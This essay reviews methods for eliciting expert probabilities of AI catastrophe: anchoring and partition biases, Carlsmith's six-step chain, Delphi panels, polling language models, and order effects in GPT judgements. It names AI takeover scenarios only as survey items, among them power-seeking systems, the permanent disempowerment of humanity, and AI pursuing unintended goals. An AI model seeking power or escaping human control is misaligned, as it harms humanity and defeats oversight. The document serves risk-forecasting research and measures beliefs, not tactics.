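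Experts who are asked twice may anchor on their first answer. *Partition Dependence and Carryover Biases in Subjective Probability Assessment Surveys* models this effect in online and workbook surveys. Suppose an expert would say 5% if asked only for a percentage and 1% if asked only for odds, but moves the second answer halfway towards the first. The answers are then 5% and 3% if the percentage comes first, or 1% and 3% if the odds do. Either way, the formats appear to differ by two points instead of four, and the midpoint is 4% or 2% depending on the order. Organisers should therefore randomise the order and keep the first answers, which the second question cannot have influenced.

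An expert who settles on the lower of two figures should also consider whether the reasoning behind it might be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that a tiny estimate is suspect if the chance of a flaw in the argument is much larger than the estimate itself. Suppose an argument puts a risk at one in a million, but has a 1% chance of being flawed, in which case the risk would be 1%. The overall risk is then

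0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0001

or about one in 10,000, a hundred times the original figure.

### Familiar risks for comparison

People find it hard to tell one tiny probability from another. Dreksler and colleagues explained to respondents what 0%, 50% and 100% mean before asking about subjective experience in AI, but this would not help anyone choose between 1% and 0.001%. Morris suggests asking respondents whether a risk is higher or lower than a known one, such as being struck by lightning.

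The format of the comparisons matters too. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that readers may think 1 in 700 is a greater risk than 1 in 500, because 700 is the larger number. The usual remedy is to use the same denominator throughout. For example, about 33 of every 10 million people will die from lightning at some point, and one of every 10 million newborns will become US president.

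College graduates surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave far lower estimates after reading a list that included such rare events. A fairer list would have to be balanced, but there is no neutral way to balance it. A list with one event for each tenfold step from 1 in 10 to 1 in 10 million has its midpoint at 1 in 10,000, while a list spaced evenly in percentage points has its midpoint near 50%. If people are drawn to the middle, the two lists will produce very different estimates. Organisers could randomly assign people to different lists and report how much the estimates differ.

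The number of answer options can have a similar effect. In five studies, *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* found that people's probabilities depended on how the researchers had divided up the possibilities. People seemed to start by giving every listed outcome an equal chance and then adjust too little. The bias was smaller among people who knew the subject, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* describes such answers as a mixture, which we can write as

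stated probability = (1 − *w*) × *s* + *w*/*n*

where *s* is the probability the person's own view of the evidence supports, *n* is the number of listed outcomes and *w* is the pull towards equal shares. Suppose *s* is 1% and *w* is 0.2. With two outcomes, extinction or no extinction, the person says 10.8%. With five, the person says 4.8%. This might partly explain why AI researchers gave the worst outcome a lower average when they divided 100% among five possibilities than when they answered a direct question about extinction.

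### Splitting the risk into steps

Forecasters can also break a prediction into a chain of events and estimate the probability of each, assuming that all the earlier ones have happened. Joe Carlsmith did this with six steps in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), which considers catastrophes by 2070. In 2023, superforecasters working for the company Good Judgment estimated probabilities for the same steps. The table compares their medians with Carlsmith's original figures.

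| Step | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI that can plan and act becomes feasible | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| Making it safe is much harder than making it merely attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| Some systems seek power and do great damage | 65% | 25% |
| This leads to the permanent disempowerment of humanity | 40% | 5% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
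| All six multiplied together | 5% | 0.2% |

The estimates for each step show much more clearly than the totals where the two sides disagree. The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three steps and far more optimistic about the last three. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

The superforecasters' median for the whole chain was 1%, but the product of their medians for the steps was 0.2%, so a reader could quote either figure from the same exercise. The gap doesn't prove that any forecaster was inconsistent, because the product of the medians need not equal the median of the forecasters' individual products.

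Splitting a claim into more steps can lower its estimated probability. Suppose a claim is 90% likely and someone divides it into 20 smaller claims that must all be true. Giving each a 95% chance and multiplying produces only 36%. Each would need about 99.5% to reach 90% overall, which *Generalization and the multiple stage fallacy* points out can look uncomfortably extreme. In *The multiple stage fallacy*, Yudkowsky gives the example of the analyst Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. After four of them, Silver's method implied a 25% chance, while prediction markets gave 74%. Yudkowsky's main explanation for such errors is that people forget to assume that the earlier stages have succeeded when they estimate the later ones. Earlier success is often evidence that the later stages will succeed too.

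*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* argues that listing alternative routes to disaster can push an estimate up. If someone gives each of ten independent routes a 5% chance, which few people would think extreme, the chance of at least one is 40%.

Carlsmith acknowledges the danger of splitting an argument into many steps, but replies that using few can hide how many things have to happen. In *Draft report on existential risk from power seeking AI*, he mentions an appendix that restates the argument with fewer premises and in both positive and negative forms. Organisers could test the effect of these choices by randomly assigning experts to groups given two, six or twelve steps, and asking another group about the steps that would have to go right for humanity to survive.

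A chain also leaves out every route that doesn't pass through all its steps, so Carlsmith treats his result as a lower bound. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds the missing part explicitly:

*P*(*E*) = *P*(*E* and *C*) + *P*(*E* and not *C*)

Here *E* is an existential outcome and *C* is the specified catastrophe. The second term covers existential outcomes that occur without that catastrophe, such as a gradual and permanent loss of human control.

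Experts should let a computer multiply the probabilities of the steps, since products are hard to judge intuitively. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, asked members of the public to divide an imaginary $100 million among three threats to humanity's survival. Participants spread the money too evenly and spent too little on the threats humanity was least likely to survive. Describing the problem in terms of survival did not fix this.

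### Showing experts the group's answers

In the Delphi method, experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Anonymity should make it easier to disagree with a famous colleague. Seeing other people's reasons can also reveal that two experts differ only because one misread a definition.

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used the method with 272 experts from 37 countries. The experts considered 24 risks over a five-year horizon. They did so in three rounds, in September, October and November 2025, and 214 of them completed all three. Between rounds, they saw other participants' reasons and histograms of the ratings. For each risk in their own area, they divided 100% among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming nobody takes further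 measures against AI risks, and once assuming governments and companies take practical, cost-effective ones.

| Risk | Average chance of catastrophe, no further measures | With practical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18% | 11% |
| AI pursuing unintended goals | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

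In University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026), experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe without further measures. With further measures, five risks were still above 10% and all 24 were at least 5%. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses or damage to democracy on a similar scale, which is a far milder outcome than extinction. The definition lists deaths first, but an expert could have been thinking mainly of financial losses.

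Saeri and colleagues describe the results as expert beliefs, not tested frequencies. They note that the experts specialised in AI risk rather than forecasting, that worried people may have been keener to take part, and that the categories overlap. Some risks had as few as 34 raters. The finding that every risk reached a 5% chance of catastrophe may also partly reflect the use of five levels of harm, though the study did not test this. Splitting the probability equally among the levels would put 20% on catastrophe, so experts who gave that equal split a weight of one quarter (*w* = 0.25) would assign a 5% chance of catastrophe even to a risk they considered harmless.

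The study also had no comparison group without feedback, so it can't show whether the rounds improved the estimates. In later rounds, the questionnaire filled in people's previous answers, which saved time but may have anchored their new answers.

A panel's estimate may not become more accurate when its members converge. Suppose five experts put a risk at 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 40%, then see the results and each move halfway towards the median of 10%. Their answers become 5.5%, 7.5%, 10%, 15% and 25%. The range has halved, but the median hasn't changed, and if the best-supported answer was 1%, the one expert who gave it has moved away from it. Panels don't always converge, either. Saeri and colleagues report that their experts still disagreed sharply about the chance of catastrophe after three rounds. To test whether seeing the group's numbers helps, organisers could show a random half of a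 panel the numbers and reasons, show the other half only the reasons, and score both on questions that resolve within a year.

### Asking AI models

AI models have no professional reputation to protect, and organisers can ask them the same question thousands of times. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models the AI Impacts question about the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment.

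| | 241 models | 1,321 AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |

More reasoning hardly changed the models' best estimates, though maximum reasoning raised the upper end of their uncertainty ranges by 2.7 percentage points compared with medium reasoning. More expensive models gave higher estimates, rising from 7% for a typical model at the lowest prices to 13.2% at the highest. Kauk treats price as a rough sign of capability, so more capable models may detect more of the danger, but the difference could also come from how companies train them.

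The narrow range is not evidence of accuracy. Kauk warns that the answers probably reflect developers' training choices and the models' training data, including published polls of experts. The explanations in 18% of the answers mentioned surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters. If the models' errors had a correlation of 0.5, a hypothetical but plausible figure, 241 answers would be about as informative as two independent ones.

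Kauk used a single English prompt, so the study doesn't show whether wording affects the models as it affects researchers. Testing this would be cheap, since all 3,330 requests cost about $35. Kauk could give the models the version about loss of control and check whether their estimates are higher than those for AI advances in general.

The order of evidence can affect some models' judgements. Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 six simplified criminal cases from Poland. Each case contained evidence of guilt and evidence of innocence, with either presented first. The table shows average ratings from 1 (definitely innocent) to 10 (definitely guilty) when the model gave a single rating after reading all the evidence.

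| Judge | Evidence of guilt first | Evidence of guilt last | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.54 | 4.77 | 1.23 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.79 | 5.02 | 0.23 |
| People | 4.54 | 5.38 | 0.84 |

The human participants were Polish judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and laypeople from an earlier experiment. Like them, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 gave more weight to what came last. The effect was larger for all three when they also had to give a rating halfway through, reaching 1.80 points for GPT-4o, 0.60 for GPT-5.2 and 1.77 for people.

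Telling the models to act as legal experts, reason carefully or be ready to justify their answers did not reliably remove the effect. The instruction to reason carefully reduced it by about a third of a point in GPT-4o. GPT-5.2 dates from December 2025, and more recent models may do better. Order effects are easier to measure in models than in people, because organisers can show the same model both orders in separate sessions without the first affecting the second. Averaging the two answers still has the same weakness as it does with people.

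### Ranking the procedures

The ranking below reflects how good the evidence is that each procedure does its job.

| Rank | Procedure | Evidence | Tried on AI risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Random wording and order | Repeatedly exposed shifts in AI researchers' answers | Yes, for wording; apparently not for the order of arguments |
| 2 | Correcting inconsistent answers and averaging | Reduced intelligence analysts' errors on a problem with a known answer | No |
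| 3 | Splitting the risk into steps | Located disagreements, with no test of accuracy | Yes |
| 4 | Delphi feedback | Collected reasons and revised ratings, with no comparison group | Yes |
| 5 | Comparison risks | May have greatly lowered college graduates' estimates, but the format changed too | Yes, but not with experts |
| 6 | AI models as judges | Models agreed closely, but probably not independently | Yes |

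Random assignment ranks first because it has worked with the relevant experts and subject, although it only detects distortions. There is better evidence that correcting inconsistent answers improves accuracy, but that evidence comes from a puzzle about tribes, and the researchers, rather than the analysts who answered it, made the corrections. The order of the lower four procedures is debatable because nobody has shown that any of them makes estimates of AI risk more accurate.

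Reciprocal scoring and adversarial collaboration, two procedures from the tournament and its follow-up, are hard to place in the same ranking. Tests on the public provide better evidence for reciprocal scoring than exists for most procedures in the table, but it could reward experts for copying a mistaken group. Adversarial collaboration clarified disagreements about AI risk without resolving them. Organisers could combine individual training with any of these procedures.

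A standing panel could compare several of these procedures directly. Its organisers could randomly assign members to a plain question, two formats with reconciliation, a chain of steps or Delphi feedback, and then ask all of them about AI developments due within a year. They could use Brier scores to find which procedure made those forecasts more accurate. For estimates of extinction risk, they could check only whether a procedure made answers less sensitive to wording, and they would need to test this with wordings the experts had not already reconciled.
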